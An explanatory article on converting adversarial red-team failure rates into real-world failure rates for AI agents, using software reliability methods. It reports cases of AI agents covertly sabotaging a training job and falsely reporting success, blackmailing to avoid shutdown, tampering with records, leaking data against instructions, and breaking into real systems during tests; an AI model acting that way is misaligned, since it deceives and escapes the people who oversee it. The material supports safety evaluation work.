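# Translating adversarial red-team failure rates into expected real-world failure rates for AI agents

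## What does a red-team failure rate measure, and how does a deployment failure rate differ?

Red-teaming means searching an AI system for ways to make it fail. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Developers now red-team AI agents, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. An agent is usually a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and send messages, and chooses each step based on the results of the last.

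Red teams used to report mainly examples of failures. A single reproduced failure works as what *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls an "existence proof", and needs no statistics. Increasingly, red teams also report percentages. A red-team failure rate is the share of adversarially chosen tests in which the system shows a defined failure. Developers, regulators and users mostly want to know the deployment failure rate, which is how often the same failure happens in real use, per turn, per session or per task. The two rates can differ by many orders of magnitude.

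### Eleven sabotaged runs out of twenty

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) is a set of case studies published on Anthropic's alignment blog. In one of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is the main research agent on a fictional AI project. The team is about to run a training job that removes a model's internal representations of introspection. In the backstory, the agent has already objected twice that the model would lose the ability to withdraw consent. The project lead has restricted the agent's posting rights and queued the job for 22:00.

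In the transcript the researchers chose to present, Gemini notices that the job will load a cached file without checking it against the approved one. Gemini then plants a file of the right shape with every value set to zero. The job trains for three hours, removes nothing and leaves normal-looking logs, and Gemini reports a successful run. It admits the change only when the lead asks directly whether the run used the approved files.

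To see how often this happens, the researchers ran the same scenario 20 times per model. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which a second model plays the human characters. A grader is the person, program or model that decides whether a transcript contains a failure. Here the grader was GPT-5.5, which sorted each finished transcript into one category. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the job in 19 of its 20 runs, hiding what it had done in 11 and telling the team in the other eight. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs.

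So the red-team failure rate for covert sabotage is 11/20, or 55%. With so few runs the figure is loose, and the standard way to express the looseness is a Wilson interval. For an observed share p in n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

which for 11 out of 20 gives about 34% to 74%. The interval describes what another batch of runs of this one scenario might show. It leaves out errors by the grader, as Lynch and colleagues point out. It also leaves out the choice of scenario, and that is the larger omission. The researchers wrote scenarios, ran them, read the transcripts and revised, in this case mostly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Twenty thousand more runs would pin the percentage down to within a point and still say nothing about any other situation.

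The researchers call their frequencies "a rough ballpark" and warn that the search was "deliberately aimed at finding interesting failures". They also decline to rank models by these rates, since a low rate may only mean that the search never found the version of the scenario that would have made that model fail.

### Exposure

What the 55% lacks is exposure, meaning how often a given kind of situation arises in real use. Divide all use into situations that do not overlap, and the deployment failure rate is

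deployment failure rate = Σ over situations (share of use in that situation × probability of failure in that situation)

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the version of the deployment failure rate that software engineers use. It scores each possible demand on a program as 1 if the program fails and 0 if it does not, then averages the scores, weighting each by the probability of that demand in operation. The full set of these probabilities is called the operational profile. A language model can fail on a demand in one run and succeed in the next, so the probability that it fails on that demand replaces the 1 or 0.

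Suppose Gemini's 55% holds in every real situation that resembles the simulated one. Then there would be 550 covert sabotages per million sessions if such situations come up once in a thousand sessions, but only 0.55 if they come up once in a million. The experiment doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth. Applying the Wilson interval to the first figure gives a range of roughly 340 to 740, a factor of about two, while the uncertainty about exposure in this example spans a factor of a thousand. Anyone with a fixed budget would therefore do better to spend it on measuring exposure than on repeating the test.

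The sum also includes failures outside the red-team situation. Suppose the same agent commits covert sabotage in one of every 10,000 ordinary sessions, which adds about 100 failures per million sessions. If the red-team situation occurs once in a thousand sessions, it still accounts for most of the failures. If it occurs once in a million, it accounts for about half a percent of them, so the red-team failure rate has little effect on the total.

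A red-team failure rate measures how often an agent fails in one constructed situation. The predecessor study, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, reported a simulated blackmail rate of 96% for Claude Opus 4 in a scenario where blackmail could prevent its shutdown. To estimate how much this situation adds to the deployment failure rate, that 96% has to be multiplied by the share of real sessions in which an agent faces shutdown and holds compromising material, and that share may be very small.

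Deciding how narrowly to define the situations is difficult. Lynch and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with single model calls instead of agents. They showed a model transcripts in which another AI refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked it to label whether that AI had complied with its operator. When the prompt stated that "non-compliant" examples would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the prompt attached that penalty to the other label, it did so in 3.3%. The transcripts and correct answers were the same in both cases. If one sentence can change a failure rate that much, "agents that disagree with their team" is much too broad a category for the 55% figure to apply to.

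### The worst case found is neither an average nor a ceiling

A deployment failure rate is an average over everything users do, whereas a red team reports on situations it selected because the system did badly in them. Zhao separates testing to find faults, which favors hard and suspicious cases, from acceptance testing, which treats the system as already in use and checks whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Both kinds of testing are legitimate. Similarly, *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, treats red-teaming as one phase of a broader testing process.

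The deployment failure rate can exceed the red-team figure. The deployment rate is an average across situations, so it cannot exceed the highest failure probability in any of them, but the red-team search finds only the highest among the situations it tried. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an extreme case in which all the failures sit in a region that the tests almost never enter and that users almost always do. The tests can then find no failures even though the product fails constantly. Without some assumption that links the test distribution to the real one, a test with no failures places no limit on the deployment failure rate.

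Researchers can measure how much red-team inputs differ from deployment inputs, at least for chat prompts. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. In textual similarity, prompts within the test sets scored about 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the real queries.

Failure rates vary a lot across the summer 2026 case studies, even though every scenario came from a search for failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the training job in 11 of 20 runs, tampered with company records in a fraud scenario in 6 of 20, and leaked confidential material in a whistleblowing scenario in 1 of 20. Small revisions to a scenario can also change the rate. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked in none of its 20 runs of the final whistleblowing scenario, but leaked more often in earlier drafts, where a human colleague played a more active part.

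### Per what?

Exposure also means the number of uses that failures are divided by, and the two factors in the identity have to use the same unit. The 55% is a rate per run of a long scenario, which is closest to a session. If sessions average 50 turns, 550 failures per million sessions is 11 per million turns. A rate per hour would need a further conversion.

Red-team reports are often vague about the unit that a failure rate counts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined attack success rates for jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a chat model's refusals. These rates normally count the goals that an attacker achieved, but studies differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. In one study, a method that drew 392 responses per harmful request and kept the most promising had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for a rival method that drew a single response. A large part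 of such a gap can come from the number of tries, because a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 independent tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of a set of plain harmful requests from Llama 2 7B Chat, at a setting that makes its output highly variable, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

For the company that runs the model, both figures are true, but the per-try figure applies to the number of requests, while the 392-try figure applies to the number of people willing to ask 392 times.

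Kaur gives an example where the published numbers are not enough to convert a rate per prompt into a rate per response. In its model card for Claude 2, a chat model, Anthropic reported harmful output on 4 of 328 test prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response is between 0.24% and 1.2%. Kaur also warns that a human expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the answer to the last, has run one trial, and that counting it as a hundred makes the evidence look far stronger than it is.

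For agents, the choice of denominator can affect the failure rate more than any other factor. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that the models had been told were simulations. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the first review covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, spanning six runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident that the first review missed, and reports that a much wider scan found no others of similar or worse severity.

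| Count | Divided by | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs | 141,006 evaluation runs | 43 |
| 3 incidents | 141,006 evaluation runs | 21 |
| 4 incidents | 9.2 million transcripts flagged for closer review | 0.43 |
| 4 incidents | about 481 million transcripts scanned | 0.008 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 5,000, but almost none of that difference reflects how the models behaved. The wide scan included non-cyber evaluations, training environments and subagent logs, and a first pass found signs of internet access in only a small part of this material. None of the four rows gives a deployment failure rate, because all the incidents happened in tests.

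### Failures that someone provokes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use of AI from malfunctions, and the identity behaves differently for each. In the fraud scenario of Lynch and colleagues, a fictional founder who is closing his company asks the agent to tidy a spreadsheet line that shows a $35,000 transfer to himself. GPT-5.5 replaces the line with a generic reserve. It tampered with records in 13 of 20 runs, while DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The researchers call this harmful compliance because the model goes along with a harm the user wants. The sabotage case, in which Gemini planted the zeros without being asked, belongs to what they call agentic misalignment, where the model acts on a motive of its own against its instructions.

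For sabotage of that kind, exposure depends on how often honest work happens to produce the triggering circumstances. Honest users don't seek out those circumstances, so the shares in the sum stay roughly constant during measurement. For harmful compliance, exposure depends on how many people ask for help with fraud. Determined attackers are even harder to count, because they drop requests that fail and repeat those that work. Their share of use in a given situation therefore rises with the model's probability of failing there, and an estimate made before an attack becomes known can be useless a week later. For this reason, Zhao treats reliability separately from security, which needs its own threat analysis. Data are also scarce, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare with the test sets.

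The way a red team finds a failure doesn't determine whether the failure involves an attacker. The sabotage scenario came from a deliberate search but contains no attacker. The fraud scenario produced both kinds of failure. In another run, GPT-5.5 first helped the founder, then found stronger evidence against him, leaked facts from his files to the lawyer, and warned the investors from his laptop after he had told it to stop. A single failure rate for that scenario would combine events with unrelated exposures.

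### What a translation needs

Converting a red-team failure rate into a deployment failure rate requires an estimate of how often the tested situations occur in deployment, counted in the same unit as the test. The agent must also behave the same way in testing and deployment, and both rates must use the same definition of failure.

It is a strong assumption that an agent will behave the same way in testing and deployment, because the system tested is rarely the system deployed. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behavior as a function of the model, the software around it and the context of use. They imagine two medical assistants built on identical models. One answers a question about drug interactions immediately, while the other must first collect the patient's history and medications.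 Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point about agents: any test of an agent evaluates the model and its surrounding software together. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations contained some unrealistic instructions and tools. A model may also act differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

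The definition of failure can change the measured red-team rate. Counting every unauthorized intervention, disclosed or not, raises Gemini's rate from 55% to 95%. Some test sets also include requests where complying is hardly a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activity from one jailbreak study and found that complying with only one would clearly break the provider's policy.

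Even with an agreed definition, a grader that is good enough for a red-team test can be hopeless on real traffic. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

measured rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of harmless cases flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. In a scenario with a true failure rate of 55%, it flags about 50% of sessions, which is close enough for most purposes. In deployment, with 550 true failures per million sessions, it flags about 10,500 sessions per million, of which roughly 10,000 are false alarms.

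## How does software reliability engineering estimate failure rates in use?

Software reliability engineering, which grew out of statistical models from the early 1970s, uses test results to estimate how often software will fail in use. Its basic rule is that testers must either test situations in the proportions in which users will produce them or know how their tests differ from those proportions and correct for the difference.

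### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect in a program. A failure occurs when an input reaches the defect and the program does the wrong thing, so a fault that no input reaches causes no failures. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) attributes the randomness of failures to the inputs. On each input a conventional program gives either a correct or an incorrect answer, but the outside world supplies the inputs in an unpredictable order.

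To estimate how often a program will fail in use, testers pick inputs as users would, which engineers call operational testing. Red-teaming instead searches for faults. Zhao compares the difference to learning to drive, where an instructor makes the pupil repeat the hard manoeuvres, while an examiner tries to reproduce something like ordinary driving. A pupil's mistakes on the hard manoeuvres alone would not be a sound basis for working out their accident rate.

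E. N. Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products is the classic evidence that a count of faults does not give a failure rate. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Such a fault would almost certainly never appear on one machine, but across 5,000 machines it would appear about once a year, which is presumably how IBM found it. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred of these faults prevents 0.02 failures per year on each machine, while removing a single fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many.

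A red team that has found a hundred ways to make an agent fail has a count of faults, but those faults may together add less to the deployment failure rate than one ordinary mistake that the agent makes whenever a filename contains a space.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use Adams's finding to explain why debugging improves reliability less and less as it continues. Testers run into the frequent faults first, and each later repair removes a rarer one. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

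They were also pessimistic about using tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, as red teams would like to do. They wrote in 1993 that nobody could do this, because nobody knew how to measure how much "stress" an environment puts on software. They regarded stress testing as a debugging aid rather than a way to estimate reliability.

### Building a profile and drawing tests from it

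Operational testing takes its inputs from the operational profile. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) sets out a systematic way to build one. The profile is made up of operations, which StickyMinds' *More reliable software faster and cheaper* defines as major tasks that return control to the system when complete.

Musa's usual example is a telephone product called Fone Follower. In slides from Musa (1999), an answered voice call for a subscriber without a pager has probability 0.18, an unanswered one has probability 0.17, and a fax call has probability 0.15. The remaining operations bring the total to 1. To get these probabilities, engineers list the operations, count or estimate how often each occurs over some period, and divide each count by the sum of all the counts.

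To draw a test, the tester picks an operation at random according to these probabilities and then picks a concrete input for it. In a thousand tests of Fone Follower, about 180 would be answered voice calls without a pager. The tester is after the weighted average from the previous section, which engineers call the probability of failure on demand:

probability of failure on demand = Σ over demands x of P(x) · O(x)

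Here P(x) is the probability of demand x in use, and O(x) is the probability that the system fails on it. There are far too many possible demands to evaluate this sum directly, so testers estimate it by sampling. If they draw tests from the profile, common demands appear more often than rare ones, as they do in use, and the share of tests that fail estimates the sum. Testers can also run rare or dangerous demands more often than users would, then weight the results to correct for the difference. This technique is called importance sampling, and it cannot estimate the failure rate for kinds of demands that were never tested.

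Engineers have to decide how finely the profile should divide use. A calculator that ignores spaces gives the same answer to "17+25" with or without them, so one entry in the profile can cover both. A language model's answer may change with the format of the prompt. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A profile for a language model therefore has to cover how people phrase a request as well as what they request.

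### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a tester draws n tasks from the profile and sees no failures. The failure rate might still be above zero, and the question is how far above. If each task fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

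p ≈ 3/n

The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So 300 tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and a claim that it is below one in a million requires three million such tests. A single failure in those three million tests would weaken the claim.

Ten models never covertly sabotaged the training job in Lynch and colleagues' scenario, but each was run 20 times, so the true rate for each could be as high as about 14% in that scenario.

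Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar place by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test results. For an observer who starts with no particular belief, the probability that a system survives a further time t, after a time t₀ without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has even odds of lasting another thousand. Similarly, after 3,000 sessions without a failure, the chance of no failure is 50% over the next 3,000 sessions and 95% over only about the next 158.

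### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Civil aviation requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By their formula, an observer with no prior belief must see a billion failure-free hours to conclude that the next billion have a 50% chance of being failure-free.

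Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, made the same case with a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ on a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies side by side would still wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

Butler and Finelli then checked whether extrapolation could shorten testing. Engineers often fit a curve to the falling failure rate as they remove bugs, and use the curve to predict the final rate. Butler and Finelli fitted such curves to six programs from an earlier experiment and assumed that the trend would continue perfectly. To reach the target rate, testers would have to keep removing bugs until the last one alone took between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find, depending on the program.

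Strong prior belief in the software's reliability could, in principle, make up for limited testing. But in Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who tests for a thousand hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe that figure before the test starts.

Butler and Finelli describe an exception that matters for AI agents. If a system receives one input per day in use, and testing one input takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the 10⁻⁹ target in 1.32 years. They set this case aside because flight control software handles ten or more inputs per second and runs no faster in a test than in the air. Agents are often closer to the exception because they do separate tasks and a developer can run many copies at once. If a session takes ten minutes, three million sessions take 57 years one after another, but about two days on 10,000 copies.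 For a bound of one in a billion, the same 10,000 copies would need almost six years.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their basic message after 20 years but acknowledged that faster computers had made very long test campaigns feasible. They wrote that doubt then shifts to the software that runs the tests and to the oracle, which decides whether an output is wrong. For an agent, the oracle is the grader. If the grader misses a type of failure altogether, it would report a run as free of failures when the only failures were of that type.

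They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They had only worked out how much evidence each claim needs, and how much is practical to collect differs between systems. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the 1993 arguments, which concern extremely low failure rates. To show that an agent deletes the wrong files less than once in 10,000 tasks, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without that failure, well within what a large company can run.

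### One agent, two users

A failure rate estimated this way depends on the profile as well as the program. Suppose an agent manages files, and a failure means destroying something its user wanted to keep. One user is a lawyer who mostly asks questions about documents, and the other is a system administrator who mostly has old files cleared out. The agent is equally reliable for both on any given kind of task, but its overall failure rate can differ between them because they give it different mixes of tasks.

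| Task | Chance of failure | Lawyer's share of tasks | Administrator's share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about files | 0.01% | 70% | 20% |
| Edit a document | 0.1% | 29% | 30% |
| Clear out old files | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| **Failures per million tasks** | | **560** | **10,320** |

The administrator's failure rate is 18 times the lawyer's. Over a hundred tasks, the lawyer has about a 5% chance of losing something and the administrator about 65%. If a red team had tested only clearing out files, its 2% failure rate would be 36 times the lawyer's rate and about twice the administrator's, so no single conversion factor would work for both. A developer who weighted the two users equally would get 5,440 failures per million tasks, which is far from either user's rate.

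Zhao argues that reliability is specific to users because they bring different mixes of tasks, phrase the same task differently and disagree about what counts as a failure. A useful reliability claim therefore has to name the users, the unit of use, the type of failure, the model version and the confidence level. In his example, a company should accept a customer-support model only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5% per billing-dispute conversation. With a hypothetical estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, the company should not accept the model yet, even though the estimate is under the limit.

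Zhao writes about language model services and leaves a full treatment of agents to later research. An agent's profile would have to include the state of the environment, the available tools, its permissions and the points where people step in. Two customers who type identical requests would then have different profiles if only one lets the agent delete files without asking.

### Task mixes for language models

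*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which Zhao also co-authored, is the most developed attempt to apply these methods to language models. Its method, HIP-LLM, defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a specified number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks come from a given operational profile.

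The method sorts tasks into domains such as coding, and divides these into subdomains such as basic Python. The tester counts correct answers in each subdomain, estimates its success probability, and combines the estimates using the profile's probabilities as weights. When a subdomain has few tests, its estimate also draws on results from other subdomains in the same domain. People disagree about which prior beliefs are reasonable, so the assessor enters a range of them and gets a band of estimates instead of a single curve.

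Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried this on four models and four public test sets. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, which has multiple-choice reading questions from high-school exams. If 80% of a user's questions resemble BoolQ and the rest resemble RACE-H, these scores imply a failure rate of about 16%, which rises to about 38% if the proportions are reversed. Zhao reports that changing only the assumed mix of these tasks substantially changed the reliability that HIP-LLM inferred for GPT-4o.

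The mix of questions can change which model looks better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0% on the same two sets, so GPT-4o comes out ahead only for a user whose questions are more than 97% yes/no. GPT-4o's 55.2% on RACE-H is odd, given that the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82.0%. If the cause lay in the answer format or the scoring rather than in reading ability, the error would carry over into the final estimate.

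None of these figures is a deployment failure rate. The researchers had no usage data, so they set the weights in proportion to the sizes of the test sets, and they warn against using such substitute weights for real deployments. The experiment shows that the mix of questions matters a great deal, but it doesn't measure the mix in actual use. It also covers only single answers, not agents carrying out tasks, because the researchers sent each question as a separate call with no history.

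### An uncertain profile

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extend HIP-LLM to systems of several agents and let the profile itself be uncertain. Suppose a log of M demands contains m of a particular kind. Instead of taking that kind's share to be exactly m/M, they give it a range

from m / (M + s) to (m + s) / (M + s)

where s is a small number that sets how much weight the prior belief gets. The range narrows as the log grows. It also gives an answer for situations that the log doesn't contain, which is the usual position with red-team scenarios. With s = 2, a situation that never appears in 1,000 sessions could have a share of up to 0.2%. If an agent failed in 55% of such sessions, as Gemini did in the sabotage scenario, the situation could contribute anything from zero to about 1,100 failures per million sessions.

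Their case study is a pipeline that looks up a chemical's official hazard statements. They tested its last step, in which a model reads saved images of a web page and lists the hazard codes. Three models did this separately, and a majority vote combined their answers. The task is narrow compared with what most people mean by an agent. The researchers had no log for this test, so they declared a profile of 20% substances with one hazard statement and 80% with several.

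No model failed on the single-statement substances. On the others, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7 of 69 and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. Weighting these results by the profile gave an estimated failure probability of 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini alone, 3.6% to 6.2% for the vote and 8.2% to 12.6% for Gemini alone. Voting protected the system from Qwen's failures but did not clearly beat using GPT-5-mini alone. If the program that counts the votes failed on 5% of demands, voting would also lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

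The researchers then let the share of single-statement substances range from 5% to 35%. This widened the band for the voting system from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so the lack of test data mattered more here than the lack of usage data. That result depends on how they set up the profile. Its two categories have estimated failure rates under voting that differ by a few percentage points, and the share varies by a factor of seven. Usage data can matter much more for a red-team scenario, whose share of use is far less certain.

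The researchers in the case study sorted substances into categories by the number of hazard statements, which is the answer the model has to find. A developer could not sort incoming requests that way and would need a feature known beforehand, such as the size of the molecule.

### Turns that fail together

The 3/n bound assumes that tests are independent, which is often its least realistic assumption for agents. Suppose a developer collects 3,000 turns without a failure, from 60 sessions of 50 turns each. If the turns are independent, the bound is 0.1% per turn. If an agent that misunderstands its task at the start then fails in every turn, the developer effectively has 60 observations, and the bound is about 5%. The correct bound is usually somewhere between the two, and it can't be determined from the number of turns alone.

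Tunctürk and colleagues had this problem with their 267 usable calls, which covered only nine substances. All of Gemini's failures came from a single substance. If GPT-5-mini's 70 clean runs on multi-statement substances were independent, they would give an upper bound of about 4% on its failure rate there. But they cover only seven substances, and seven clean tests give an upper bound of about 35%. When the researchers reran their analysis with substances as the unit, the upper end of GPT-5-mini's overall range rose from 3.6% to 33.5%. The ranges for the vote and for GPT-5-mini then overlapped so much that the data could not distinguish the two.

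HIP-LLM avoids the problem by counting whole tasks, each run in a fresh session without memory. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues state that agentic workflows, where one task affects the next through memory or tools, violate the assumption and need a different model. For an agent, an obvious first fix is to count sessions instead of turns. This helps less if the agent keeps notes between sessions or works in the same folder every day, because earlier mistakes then become part of later input. Zhao adds that separate sessions can share a user, a retrieved document or a server fault, so their failures may still cluster.

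### New versions

All of these estimates also assume that the system stays the same. For a language model service, Zhao counts the model's weights, the system prompt, retrieval system, filters and routing as parts of the tested version. Changing any of them can make the old evidence less relevant. He cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences in behavior between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

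Repairs also change the software. Littlewood and Strigini note that most models of debugging assume every fix is perfect, although a bad fix can raise the failure rate by any amount. According to Adams's work, some large systems eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. Retraining an agent to remove a failure that a red team found therefore produces a new agent, and the count of failure-free test runs restarts from zero unless there is a reason to carry over the earlier runs.

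A developer's record with earlier versions is one such reason, but it gives limited support. If n earlier products all met their reliability target and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful versions, that probability is 6/7, or about 86%. This assumes that the sixth version is similar to the first five, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity.

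## Can failures too rare for ordinary testing be estimated statistically?

They can, if the tester knows enough about how the tests relate to real use. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of ordinary tests needed to measure a failure rate p with a relative error of ε:

n > (1 − p) / (p · ε²)

Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million tests, and estimating a rate of one in a billion with the same relative error takes about 100 billion.

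Two methods can estimate the rate of rare failures with far fewer tests than ordinary testing needs. One is importance sampling, which the previous section introduced. The other is tail extrapolation, in which testers measure how close the system comes to failing on each test, then use the worst results to estimate the risk of failure over a larger number of uses.

### Oversampling and correcting

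As before, P(x) is the probability of case x in real use, and O(x) is the probability that the agent fails on it. Let Q(x) be the probability that the tester picks x. The tester draws n cases from Q, runs the agent on each, and records c = 1 for a failure and c = 0 otherwise. Each result is then multiplied by its importance weight, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x):

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · cᵢ

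If the tester picks a case 50 times as often as users produce it, a failure there counts for 1/50. To see why the estimate comes out right on average, take a single test. The tester picks x with probability Q(x), the agent fails on it with probability O(x), and the failure counts for w(x). The expected value is therefore

Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · O(x) = Σ P(x) · O(x)

Q cancels, leaving the deployment failure rate. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

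This works only if the tester can compute P(x)/Q(x) for every case tested. Q(x) must also be above zero wherever a failure can occur in use. Otherwise the sum on the left leaves those failures out, and the estimate is too low.

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many rounds of testing, but a developer usually runs only one round, and its estimate can be far off. The lawyer's file-managing agent in the previous section failed on 560 tasks per million. Clearing out old files made up 1% of the tasks and failed 2% of the time. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 tasks, half of them clear-outs. Each clear-out has a weight of 1%/50% = 0.02, and each other task has a weight of 99%/50% = 1.98. About ten clear-outs fail, which adds about 200 per million to the estimate. In about five rounds out of six, none of the other 500 tasks fails, and the estimate stays at about 200. In the sixth, a single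 failure with weight 1.98 adds 1,980 per million, which makes the estimate almost four times too high.

Large weights cause these jumps. Testers can cap the weights at 1/ε by drawing a fixed share ε of the tests directly from the operational profile. Corso and colleagues call this defensive importance sampling and note that it limits the worst-case variance.

### Simulated cars and humanoids

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* how much testing this can save. One of their agents drove a simulated car and failed if the car hit a wall, while the other kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if the humanoid fell. Neither agent was a language model.

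The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes and was trained for fewer than 300,000, so the researchers had too few falls to learn where the finished agent was weak. They instead trained a neural network on the failures of earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. For any starting condition x, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose, the network predicts a failure probability f(x).

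To choose the tests, the researchers drew starting conditions from the simulator's normal distribution and kept each one with probability √f(x). They thus kept 10% of the starts with a predicted failure probability of 1%, but only 1% of the starts with a predicted probability of 0.01%. The square root is the choice that minimizes the variance of the estimate if the predictions are right. The weight then simplifies to

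w(x) = Z / √f(x)

where Z is the average of √f over normal starts. P(x) has dropped out, so nobody had to calculate how likely a particular track was. It was enough to draw many tracks cheaply from the normal distribution and run the expensive agent on a few of them.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
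| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. The last two give the episodes needed for a 95% chance that the estimate is within a factor of three of the true rate. The predictor reduced the episodes needed for estimation by a factor of 14 for driving and 34 for the humanoid. It reduced the episodes needed to find a single failure much more, by factors of about 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid.

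Estimating the humanoid's failure rate took about 450 times as many episodes as finding one fall. A search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate needs samples of every kind of failure that matters. If the predictor rates some dangerous starting conditions as safe, the tests rarely include them, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate will often be too low as a result. The method also assumes that the failures of earlier versions of an agent are related to those of the final version.

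This efficiency matters when a developer has to choose between versions. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Of these, 36 never failed under random testing, so it could not distinguish between them. The version chosen by the predictor-based test was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

Roboticists still use the approach. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a controller for the Go2 robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs. At that rate, observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs. Its testers oversample critical scenarios but give every scenario some chance of being selected.

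### Why red-team prompts rarely have a weight

A simulator's programmer sets the probabilities of its starting conditions, but nobody sets them for the situations that a language model agent meets in deployment. To weight a hand-written red-team scenario, testers need the probability that it would arise in deployment and the probability that it would be chosen for testing, and usually neither is known.

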